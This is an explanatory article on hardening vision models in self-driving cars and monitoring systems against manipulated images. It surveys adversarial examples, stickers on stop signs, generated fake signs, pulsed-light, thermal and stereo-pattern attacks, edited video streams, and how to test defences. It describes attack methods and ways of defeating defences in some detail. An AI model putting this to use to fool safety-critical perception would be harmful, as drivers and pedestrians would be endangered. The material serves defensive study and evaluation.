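# Hardening vision models against manipulated camera images in safety-critical systems

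## How a camera image becomes a decision, and where it can be altered

A vision model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that interprets the pixels of an image, for example as a stop sign, a red light or a gauge needle pointing to 40. Cars, robots, drones and industrial monitoring systems act on these interpretations, often without anyone checking the image first. Anyone who can change the image may therefore be able to change the action. Hardening is any change to a model, or to the system around it, that makes manipulated images less likely to cause a wrong decision.

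A car is driving down a city street at 30 miles per hour. There is a stop sign ahead, and the traffic light at the next junction is red. The software only has to find the sign, because the sign never changes. It must also read the light's indicator state, which is the current setting of something that changes, such as a traffic light, brake light, panel lamp or gauge.

### From the street to the brakes

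Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) describe how a camera forms an image in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey). The lens focuses light from the sign and the lamp on an array of tiny sensing elements. These cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of filters sits on top of them. In the common Bayer pattern, each block of four has one red, one blue and two green filters. A circuit then turns brightness into numbers. Many sensors do this one line at a time, which is called a rolling shutter.

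The numbers travel down a cable to an image signal processor, which rebuilds full colour for every pixel from the mosaic. *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists the usual further steps as removing the sensor's dark-current offset, correcting colour, narrowing the brightness range and sharpening. The processor may also crop, shrink or compress the picture. Software further along sends exposure settings back to the sensor, so one frame affects how the camera captures the next.

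The next stage is the detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each box. A classifier only assigns a single label to the whole image. This difference matters in the history below.

Detectors miss things, so a tracker links their results from frame to frame. It starts a track once the detector has found an object in a set number of consecutive frames, and drops it only after the object has been missing for another set number (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*). Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, starts a track after four frames and drops it after six. One research tracker also starts after four but drops after forty. At 20 frames a second, the car covers about 4 metres in six frames and about 27 metres in forty. The *Perception Component Reference Implementation Design* for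 Autoware, another open-source driving system, includes a component that uses the tracker's output to fill gaps in detection.

The planner uses the list of tracked objects to decide whether to brake. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the braking distance at 30 miles per hour is around 15 metres, so the car cannot stop at the line if the stop sign first appears on the list when the car is closer than that. A hiding attack, which makes a real object go undetected, therefore has to keep the sign off the list until the car is that close, and hiding it for only a few frames is not enough.

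The red light takes another route. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* sets it out for version 2.0, an older release:

1. A detailed map supplies the position of the light, and the software works out where it should appear in the image.
2. The software picks the camera with the longest focal length that still has all the lights in view.
3. A detector searches a generous area around the expected spot and draws an exact box.
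4. A classifier gives each box four probabilities: red, yellow, green and black, where black also covers "not certain".
5. A last step corrects the colour over time. If the result is black or unknown, it falls back on the last reliable colour, and it changes any yellow that follows red back to red.

That last step passes on a definite red or green directly. A state-flip attack leaves an object detected but changes its reported state, so a single confident "green" is enough to make the module output the wrong colour, whereas hiding the sign takes many consecutive frames. Newer designs rely less on a single camera. Autoware's *reference implementation* merges the results of several cameras and then compares them with radio signals.

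All this describes a modular car, which has separate programs for seeing, tracking and planning. Another survey, *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), traces how errors pass through such a car and finds that at nearly every step they continue only under certain conditions. For example, a misread sign leads to a traffic violation only in some situations, and only if the car has no map data to contradict the camera. The survey doesn't cover end-to-end driving, where one network turns images into steering commands, and the same conditions may not apply there.

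### Three ways in

An attacker can alter the scene, the light on its way to the sensor, or the digital image.

Changing the scene means putting something in front of the camera, such as a sticker on a sign, a poster over the sign, or a projected picture. The camera works normally and records what is there.

An attacker can interfere with the light reaching the camera without changing anything in the street. They can aim a laser or an infrared lamp at the sensor, or flicker a light so that a rolling shutter records stripes across the frame.

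Third, an attacker can alter the image file or the stream, setting any pixel to any value. Kühr and colleagues describe an attack that injects false pictures into the connection between camera and processor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists one that intercepts camera data before the operating system handles it.

Most published attacks on vehicle cameras start outside the vehicle. In Kühr and colleagues' risk table, 32 of 38 enter through the physical world. They conclude that attacks later in the chain generally do more damage but are harder to carry out, because the attacker has to break in first. They gave the attack on the camera cable their lowest risk score because it takes several experts, custom equipment and access to within 10 centimetres. That ranking holds for cars, but a monitoring service that accepts uploaded photographs opens the third route to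 anyone with an account.

The entry point also determines which protections can work. For example, a camera can sign each image by computing a code from the pixel values with a secret key, which lets a recipient check that nobody has changed them since. This exposes an image swapped on the cable, but it cannot expose a sticker on the sign or a laser shone into the lens. Both affect the image before the camera signs it, so the signature is still valid.

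### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misreads it but a person would not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered and named these examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013). For every network and every image they tested, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong answer.

The usual definition is an optimisation problem. In close to the notation of Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, the attacker looks for

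δ* = arg max L( f(x + δ), y ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

x is the image, y the right answer, f the model and δ the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the right one. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, and the attacker then changes the image to raise it. To get one particular wrong answer, such as green for red, the attacker instead lowers the loss measured against that answer. The limit ε (epsilon) is called the perturbation budget. A common value is 4/255, which is four brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

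An adversarial patch, such as a sticker, follows the same formula with a different limit. The attacker can make almost any change inside one area but none outside it. Changing every pixel of the frame, including the background, is nearly impossible from the street, so that kind of change belongs to the third route of attack.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses arithmetic to explain why four brightness steps matter. Suppose a simple model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the image as a stop sign if the total is above zero. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that the clean image scores +3, which the standard conversion turns into 95% confidence.

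Now move every value by 1/255, the smallest step the file can record: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. Each move shifts the score by only 0.00004, but all of them push the same way:

1/255 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

The score drops from +3 to −2.9, and confidence in the stop sign falls to 5%. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.015. When the directions are chosen to lower the score, the shift is the budget times the average weight times the number of values, so it grows with the size of the image even though the change to each pixel does not.

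Real networks are not this simple, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their clearest demonstration used a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Altering the images raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, much more than 4/255, because the images had only 784 pixels whose effects could add up.

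Szegedy and colleagues had already found that random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes. They added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none correctly when the digits had adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of that distortion. They also found that an image prepared against one network often fooled another, which is now called a transfer attack. Transfer matters because attackers usually can't see the target model's internals, so they need a method that works without them (a black-box attack) rather than one that relies on them (a white-box attack). Transfer was inconsistent in these tests, with error rates on the other models ranging from 2% to 87%.

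### Stickers on stop signs, 2017 to 2023

These early attacks edited image files. It was unclear whether a printed pattern would still work at different distances and angles and in different weather until Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tried one on a real stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, published at a conference in 2018). With black and white stickers on the sign, a model read it as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car.

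The model was a classifier, though, and the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before giving it to the model. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors on the same pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as clean ones. A detector never places its bounding boxes exactly, so the pattern reaches the labelling step shifted and rescaled. Lu and colleagues suspected that an attack tuned to neat crops might not survive this. Eykholt and colleagues' own tests gave some support to this explanation, as their success rate fell to 70% with rougher crops.

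The word "currently" in that title was out of date in less than a year. By July 2018, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* had reported stickers that hid a stop sign from the YOLO v2 detector in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these attacks would make a car drive through the sign, which the earlier work had not shown. They printed signs from this line of research, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and fed the resulting detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. In ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, no attack caused a violation. The tracker was always already tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

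The best of those attacks had a success rate of 71.2% when judged on the detector alone, but that figure overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over all distances, and beyond 20 metres YOLO v2 did not detect the clean sign either. By the same measure, a sign with no stickers has a success rate of about 66%.

When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance, the violation rate in simulation rose by about 70 percentage points on average. This showed that the earlier attacks failed because of how they were designed, so the zero is not reassuring. An attack succeeds at the system level when it changes what the whole product does, not just one model's output on one frame. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the same work as a reason to test on real hardware with the full control loop running.

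### Edits made with a generator

A generator is a model that produces or edits images, and the most familiar kind is the diffusion model. Its developers add random noise to a huge number of pictures and train a network to predict the noise so that software can subtract it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a written description, until an image is left.

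A generative edit changes part of a photograph in much the same way. The user marks a region, say the traffic light, and describes what should be there. The software replaces that region with noise and runs the removal steps on it, while holding the rest fixed. Because the network takes in the surroundings at every step, the new content tends to match them in lighting, perspective and grain. The red lamp goes dark, the green one lights up, and the housing may pick up a faint green glow.

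The edit differs from an adversarial example in that it changes what a person sees. The perturbation in the formula leaves the correct answer y unchanged, and anyone looking at the picture still sees red. The edit changes y to green, so when the model reports green, it is right about the picture but wrong about the street. The person making the edit doesn't need to know anything about the vision model or keep the change too small to notice, as long as it looks real.

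Hardening therefore involves two separate problems. More training can teach a model to recognize a stop sign with stickers on it, because the sign is still there in the pixels. But if an image has been edited to show a green light instead of a red one, training can't recover the red light. The evidence has to come from traces the generator left, a signature made before the edit, another camera, or the frame taken a moment earlier.

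## Choosing which manipulations to defend against

A team can't harden a vision model against every possible change to an image, so it first has to decide which changes to defend against. It does this by writing a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want and what they can do. A claim that a vision model "resists attack" means little unless it specifies the attack.

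A useful threat model answers five questions:

1. What is the attacker's goal? They may want to hide a real object, fabricate one that isn't there, or flip an indicator state. For the car in the last section, hiding the stop sign takes many frames, fabricating one takes about four, and flipping red to green may take only one.
2. What can they reach: the street, the light entering the lens, or the image data?
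3. What do they know? They may have the model itself, a similar product to practise on, or nothing.
4. What does the attack cost in money, time and skill, and does the same effort work on one car or on every car that passes?
5. Would a person on the spot notice, and would that person have any reason to act?

For example, an attacker might put stickers on a stop sign so that approaching cars don't stop. They can touch the sign but not the cars, and they have practised on a public detector without knowing which one the cars use. They pay for printing. Drivers can still read the sign and will probably take the stickers for vandalism.

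The limits on the attacker need to be just as specific. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that answer questions by looking up pictures in a collection. The attacker can add one image per question, but cannot control any text stored with it or see the system's models or instructions. Anyone running such a system can check whether their own uploads work that way.

### Objects and pictures in the scene

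An appearing attack makes the model detect an object that is not there. Sticker attacks require a real sign, but an attacker can place an appearing attack anywhere a driver might expect to see an advertisement.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DiffSign. A text-to-image model draws something like a logo or a piece of graffiti, and an optimiser adjusts the drawing until a detector reports a traffic sign, such as a stop sign. The drawing is meant to look like street art to passers-by.

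The researchers prepared the DiffSign pictures on one detector, YOLO v5, and tested them on eight, including YOLO v5. In 1,000 simulated cases, with the pictures pasted into photographs at various sizes and angles, the average success rate was 82.7%, ranging from 42.0% on DETR to 100% on Mask R-CNN. An older attack that adjusted individual pixels averaged 17.0%. It worked 98.6% of the time on the detector used to prepare it but mostly failed on the others. An attacker using DiffSign therefore doesn't need to know which detector a car uses.

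Ma and colleagues then printed the pictures and filmed them outdoors. The attack succeeded in 83.3% of frames overall, but the stop sign version succeeded in only 47.8% at night. They also drove two production cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement, and the false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. These runs used a 5 km/h speed limit sign and a children-crossing sign because one of the cars does not recognise stop signs. Success was judged by the display, so the 97% does not show whether either car would have braked. They tested braking in a simulator, where the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the older attacks, because the detector recognised those only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision.

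In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The share who thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life was 41%, much higher than the 12% to 18% for three earlier attacks, but most people still found the picture odd. The survey did not measure whether they would report an odd poster to anyone.

A further test helps explain why the attack works. Ma and colleagues generated stop signs with one feature missing and showed them to 100 people and to a detector. Without the lettering, people recognised a stop sign only 19% of the time, while the detector still reported one in 82% of images. The detector's rate fell further, to 62% without the shape and 69% without the colour. The researchers conclude that people rely mainly on a sign's text and models on its shape and colour. However, the optimiser had adjusted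 every image to trigger the detector, so the test does not cleanly measure this difference. Even with text, shape, colour and pattern all removed, the detector reported a stop sign in 54% of images, so some of the effect does not depend on those features. An attacker can still exploit the gap by leaving out the word people look for, which makes the detector only slightly less likely to report a sign. Common image filters weakened DiffSign but did not reliably stop it.

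Some hiding attacks are conspicuous to people. In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a garish computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Flock's roadside cameras read licence plates and also identify vehicles by make, colour and visible damage. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the camera recorded the Yaris but the software did not classify it as a car. Swearingen's motive was privacy. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he told reporters that his patterns defeat all 11 open-source detectors he has tried. So far, the evidence that the pattern works against Flock is one public run and Swearingen's own account of it.

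Anyone standing at the roadside would notice that car, but that makes no difference because camera networks like this process far more video than people could review. The fifth question therefore helps the defender only when someone is watching and able to respond.

### Attacks on how the camera works

Some attacks don't depend on a recognition model's mistakes. They exploit the calculations that turn light into a picture or a distance.

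A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them:

distance = focal length × gap between the lenses ÷ shift

Suppose the focal length is 800 pixels and the lenses are 10 centimetres apart. The back of a van 10 metres ahead then shifts by 8 pixels between the two images. If the van has identical, evenly spaced stripes, the software may match a stripe in one image to the wrong stripe in the other. An error of 4 pixels would make the shift either 4 pixels, which puts the van 20 metres away, or 12 pixels, which puts it 6.7 metres away.

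*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) showed that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Neural networks that estimate depth had a similar weakness. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework.

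The driving test used a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The manipulation therefore enters through the scene, even though the fault is in the depth calculation. Ordinary fences can cause the same error, so the fix is useful even if nobody ever attacks, which makes its cost easy to justify.

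Pulsed light instead interferes with how many cameras produce high dynamic range (HDR) pictures. These cameras take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for the bright parts of a scene and long ones for the shadows, and merge them into one picture. The merging assumes that the lighting stays the same. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke that assumption in *Lights, Camera, Attack* with a pulsing light, so that the exposures no longer matched.

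Shining more light at a camera could make its picture darker. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro darkened severely, as did 33.7% of those from a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera went into its low-visibility mode in all ten attack trials, but never under a steady or randomly flashing light. The researchers also tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a parked car. The area around a traffic cone went severely dark in 23.0% of frames, and the screen stopped showing the planned path.

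The attacker needs a clear line of sight, but no access to the camera or knowledge of its software. In simulation, the effect was strongest at short range, in dim surroundings, with the light aimed almost straight at the lens. Those conditions are hard to maintain against a moving car, and the test on a parked car does not show that anyone could. The attack does not apply to cameras that capture all their exposures at the same moment. Before merging the exposures, a prototype defence discards any that is inconsistent with the rest. In a controlled night-time test, it caught all 756 corrupted exposures and rejected no clean ones.

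Thermal cameras, which some self-driving companies use to find pedestrians at night, measure heat instead of visible light. Their software stretches the range of heat in view to fill the brightness levels of the picture. In many scenes the stretch is linear, so a pedestrian's brightness depends on

(pedestrian − coldest point) ÷ (hottest point − coldest point)

Suppose the sensor's readings rise linearly with temperature. In a scene running from 10°C to 40°C, a pedestrian at 30°C sits 67% of the way up the scale. If a 240°C object comes into view, the pedestrian drops to 9% and nearly blends into the background.

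In *The Heat is On*, presented in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues used a $20 heat source to reduce brightness by up to 91%. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, detectors missed up to 100% of pedestrians. The researchers also created false obstacles, with a success rate of up to 91%. One method exploits the camera's periodic recalibration and can leave a false obstacle in place for minutes after the heat source has gone. People can't see the radiation or feel the heat from more than about a metre away, so bystanders can't be relied on to notice the attack. The attacker needs to know how the camera processes its images, but can learn this from manuals and a similar camera. The researchers' countermeasure against fading pedestrians cut the loss in mAP from 50% to 4%.

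Cars often rely on thermal cameras most when the ordinary camera can't see. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of heat-based attacks, warns that a false thermal reading can then dominate the decision the car makes from its combined sensor data. An attacker might even darken the ordinary camera with pulsed light so that the car falls back on a thermal camera they have also manipulated. A threat model that lists each sensor separately would not cover this combined attack.

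### Edited files and streams

An attacker who can reach the image data has two options: a change too small to see, or a realistic edit.

In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tried to make vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, describe something else entirely, such as a cat instead of a dog. An attack succeeded only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the original was. When each pixel could change by at most four brightness steps (4/255), the attack succeeded on 38.2% of images. On video, it succeeded 35.9% of the time with a change of at most one step (1/255). An older method succeeded on only about 24% of images, even at 16/255. A team that had based its threat model on the older method would have thought its system much safer than it was.

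These were white-box attacks, and the altered images reached the model without being compressed or resized. The researchers say they measured only the effect of the substitution, not the effect of an attack someone could deploy. Getting pixel-exact images into a working product is much harder than getting knowledge of the model, because anyone can download Qwen3-VL, the main model tested.

An edit can be realistic without being pixel-exact, and ordinary commercial tools can make one. *Text2Traffic* (Lv, Feng et al., 2025) describes a generator from Baidu that edits images from vehicle and roadside cameras according to written instructions. It can add potholes, traffic cones, dogs or cardboard boxes in the right perspective. Baidu built it to produce the large amounts of training data that developers need.

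Some edits mislead models more than others. Liang and colleagues took pictures that answered a factual question, changed one detail in each so that a wrong answer looked right, and showed the edited pictures to six vision-language models. Colour changes led to the wrong answer 86.9% of the time on average, replacing an object 83.0%, altering a sign 78.6%, changing the number of objects 58.0%, and changing the layout 53.9%.

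The experiment used still pictures planted in a reference collection, not live cameras, and it counted only edits that a checking model had already accepted as convincing. The ranking is still worrying for anyone who reads indicator states, because turning a red lamp green is a colour edit. The experiment may even understate the risk for indicator reading, because a model could answer some of its questions from memory, such as how many toes a rooster has. Even when a model had answered correctly without a picture, the edited picture changed its answer to the wrong one 62.4% of the time. No model can remember whether a particular light is red at this moment, so it can check the picture only against other evidence from the scene.

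False pictures have already disrupted real operations. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in northwest England, a photograph on social media appeared to show serious damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the undamaged bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, delaying 32 services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The rail minister, Lord Hendy, called the picture AI-generated in a written answer, the Department for Transport's *Railways* (2025). Five days earlier, the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) had described its origin as unverified.

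A manipulated picture can disrupt trains even if no vision model makes a mistake. Network Rail treats such a picture as an unverified report. It slows or stops trains, sends someone to look, and checks driver reports, CCTV and structural sensors at the same time. This is sensible, but it lets anyone with a convincing picture stop trains for a while at almost no cost. The same applies to any machine whose safe response is to stop, so a threat model should count false alarms as harm.

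Asking a chatbot whether the picture was real would not have been a reliable check. A month earlier, after an attack on a train near Huntingdon, Grok told users that an AI-generated picture of an injured passenger appeared to be genuine, and Google Lens attributed the same picture to a BBC report. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) documents both errors, neither of which is known to have affected any trains.

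### When the system alters its own images

Some alterations do not come from an attacker. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, placed a diffusion model between a robot's camera and its detector to make dark scenes look like daylight. It raised the detector's mAP from 54.4% to 80.7% in simulated fog, but lowered it from 90.7% to 81.2% in overcast scenes. The benefit for driving is less certain. With the enhancer always on at sunset, the simulated car had 19.4 collisions per lap in one test and 30.4 in another, compared with 29.8 without the enhancer.

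A diffusion model fills dark areas with plausible content, and some of the enhanced images contained invented details, including altered lettering. Xu and colleagues warn that such a system could move the edge of an obstacle, erase a faint cue or add a false navigation cue. Their safeguard is to switch on the enhancer only when the detector's highest confidence falls below 0.3. The enhancer would have switched on in 0.4% of frames from recorded sunset laps.

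Running the enhancer only when the detector has found nothing it is sure of keeps invented details out of most frames. But an invented detail would have the most influence in the frames that are still enhanced, because the detector has no confident detections there. An attacker who can darken the picture may also be able to trigger the enhancer.

### Ranking five threats for one car

Suppose the car approaching the stop sign and the red light has one forward camera, which merges exposures taken one after another, and uses a diffusion model to enhance dark images. It has no stereo or thermal camera, so attacks on those sensors can be left off its list. For a delivery robot that steers by stereo depth, the striped pattern would have to go near the top.

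Each remaining threat gets two scores from 1 to 3, one for ease and one for harm. For ease, 3 means anyone could do it from the street without studying this car, 2 means it needs special preparation or the right conditions, and 1 means it requires breaking into the vehicle. For harm, 2 means needless braking or a degraded view, and 3 means driving through a stop sign or a red light. The product of the two scores determines the rank, and where threats tie, the one with better evidence from real products goes first. These scores are judgements, and another team could reasonably choose differently.

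The false stop sign ranks first because similar pictures have worked on production cars whose software the researchers had never seen. Stickers could do more harm, but they work only if they suit the car's braking distance, and Wang and colleagues achieved that only with a simulated car. Pulsed light scores 2 for harm because a traffic-light module like Apollo's uses the last reliable colour when it can't detect the lamp. The enhancer can falsify images without an attacker, but it runs rarely and most of the false details it is known to have added are minor.

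The edited red light ranks last only because the attacker has to get inside the car. In a monitoring service that accepts uploaded photographs, its ease score would rise from 1 to 3 and its total from 3 to 9, well above any other total in the table.

| Rank | Threat and goal | Access | Knowledge | Cost | Would a person on the spot notice? | Ease × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picture that the car detects as a stop sign (fabricate) | Public roadside | Any similar detector | Printing and under an hour of computing | Yes, but probably as an advert or graffiti | 3 × 2 = 6 |
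| 2 | Stickers on the real stop sign (hide) | The sign | A similar detector and the car's braking distance | Printing and careful testing | Yes, but probably as vandalism | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 3 | Pulsed light at night (hide) | Line of sight to the lens | That the camera merges successive exposures | A strong light source | Probably | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 4 | Enhancer changes a sign or lamp (no attacker) | None needed | None needed | None | No, the street looks normal | 2 × 2 = 4 |
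| 5 | Red light edited to green in the video stream (flip) | Inside the car | How the camera sends its data | Experts and custom equipment | Only someone watching the real light | 1 × 3 = 3 |

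## Measuring how vulnerable the system is

The ease and harm scores in that table are judgements, which testing can replace with measured success rates. But a weak test can be worse than none, because it gives a vulnerable system a good score. A careful team works through six stages, from the one that needs the fewest resources to the one closest to real use.

| Stage | What the team does | What it can show | What it can't show |
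|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | Runs the system on images nobody has manipulated | How often it fails without an attacker | Anything about attacks |
| Standard attacks | Runs a fixed, public set of attacks | That a model is weak | That a model is strong |
| Transfer attacks | Prepares attacks on other models | What an attacker without the model might achieve | What a better choice of stand-in would achieve |
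| Adaptive attacks | Designs attacks around the defence | Whether the defence survives someone who knows about it | That no better attack exists |
| Printed tests outdoors | Films printed attacks at many distances and angles | Whether the attack survives printing, weather and the camera | Whether the product would act on it |
| Whole product | Drives the finished car past the attack | What the product does | Why it does it, or what another product would do |

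### The clean baseline

Without a baseline on unaltered signs, ordinary failures look like successful attacks. One detector described in the first section missed so many distant stop signs that a sign with no stickers had an "attack success rate" of about 66%.

The baseline should cover the distance at which the answer matters. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, work this out for a car approaching a stop sign. With speed s in km/h, reaction time r in seconds and road friction f,

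stopping distance = (s × r ÷ 3.6) + s² ÷ (250 × f)

At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). A detector that first finds the clean sign at 40 metres therefore leaves enough room to stop only when the road is dry. In tests, poor light from fog or a low sun hurt detection more than anything else. A team needs a separate baseline for each condition, or it will attribute detection failures caused by fog to the stickers.

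### Standard and transfer attacks

If an attack finds a change within the budget that makes the model wrong, the model is vulnerable on that image. If the attack finds none, such a change may not exist, or the attack may have missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can only lower the measurement.

Different attacks fail on different images, so testers combine several. For classifiers, they usually use AutoAttack, which dates from 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks. Two follow the gradient, the direction of pixel change that raises the loss fastest. One of these accepts any wrong answer, and the other aims for particular ones. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead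 tries random changes, keeping those that help. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, which makes scores easy to compare, and the public ranking RobustBench relies on it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, because a single score doesn't show how accuracy changes with the budget. For example, model A might keep 60% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 20% at 8/255, while model B keeps 50% and 35%, so which model is better depends on the budget. In the paper's tests of real defences on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 17 moved at least five places in the ranking when the researchers varied the budget on the total size of the change.

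They also note that a high AutoAttack score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. With a limit on how much each pixel could change, their own combinations of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences.

AutoAttack makes small changes across the whole image, so it is a poor test for attacks such as a sticker on a sign. For these patch attacks, Zheng, Sun and colleagues built a test set of 94,000 images in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). It contains 94 patches made with 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' AP for people averaged 30.7%. With each of nine defences, it averaged between 56% and 77%.

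Averages can hide severe failures, though. One defence averaged 56.7% but fell to 6.4% in its worst case. Some earlier work scored defences by how accurately they located the patch. The defence that located patches best did not stop the most attacks, so defences need to be judged by whether the detector still finds the person.

The results of a transfer attack depend on the stand-in model used to prepare it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 models and found that attacks prepared on adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images, fooled other models more often than attacks prepared on ordinary ones. A test that uses only ordinary stand-ins may therefore make the system look safer than it is.

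### Attacks designed around the defence

Many published defences have passed standard tests and then failed against attackers who studied how they worked. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty such defences. Carlini and Wagner broke ten in 2017, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the most common reason for false confidence, which they called obfuscated gradients.

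Most strong attacks use the model's gradient to find image changes that cause a wrong answer. If a defence adds randomness, or a step that responds erratically to small changes, the gradient no longer leads to those image changes. The attack fails and the model looks robust, but images that fool it still exist, and an attacker who finds another way to search for them will succeed.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for avoiding overestimates of a defence's strength. It includes attacking the defence itself, using several kinds of attack, and confirming that each attack has run long enough to stop improving. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) adds that a badly chosen step size or loss can make a defence look stronger than it is.

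A recent case shows how much this can matter. A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. After adjusting the scores, CrossMax uses the third-highest score for each class instead of the average. The defence did well against AutoAttack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then attacked it with methods that already existed. All the attacks used a budget of 8/255. The long gradient search is separate from AutoAttack, and each row below it adds something to the row above:

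| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| A long gradient search | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Prepared on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Bypassing CrossMax lowered accuracy more than the other two additions to the gradient search, because CrossMax had been masking the gradient. Each test used only 100 images, so the percentages are approximate, but a fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be chance.

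A simple check would have revealed the problem earlier. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have some allowed change that makes the model misclassify it, then runs the attack. A sound attack should succeed nearly every time. The attack used in the defence's original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence that the defence worked.

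Mistakes in an attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report put the defence's robust accuracy near zero. Their attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output, so the total change could far exceed the limit of 8/255. Stanislav Fort, who co-developed the defence, found the error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gave a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with the correct limit, and the corrected report lowered this to 14%. Evaluators can catch such errors by saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program that measures the size of each change and runs the original defence again.

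Defences that clean the image with a diffusion model have a similar history. They add noise to the incoming picture and then remove it, aiming to remove the attacker's changes as well. To get the exact gradient, an attacker has to trace it back through every removal step, and storing all those steps takes a huge amount of memory. Earlier tests used approximations, which *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) obtained the exact gradient by recomputing the steps instead of storing them. One defence's robust accuracy fell from the 70.6% its developers had reported to between 43% and 46%.

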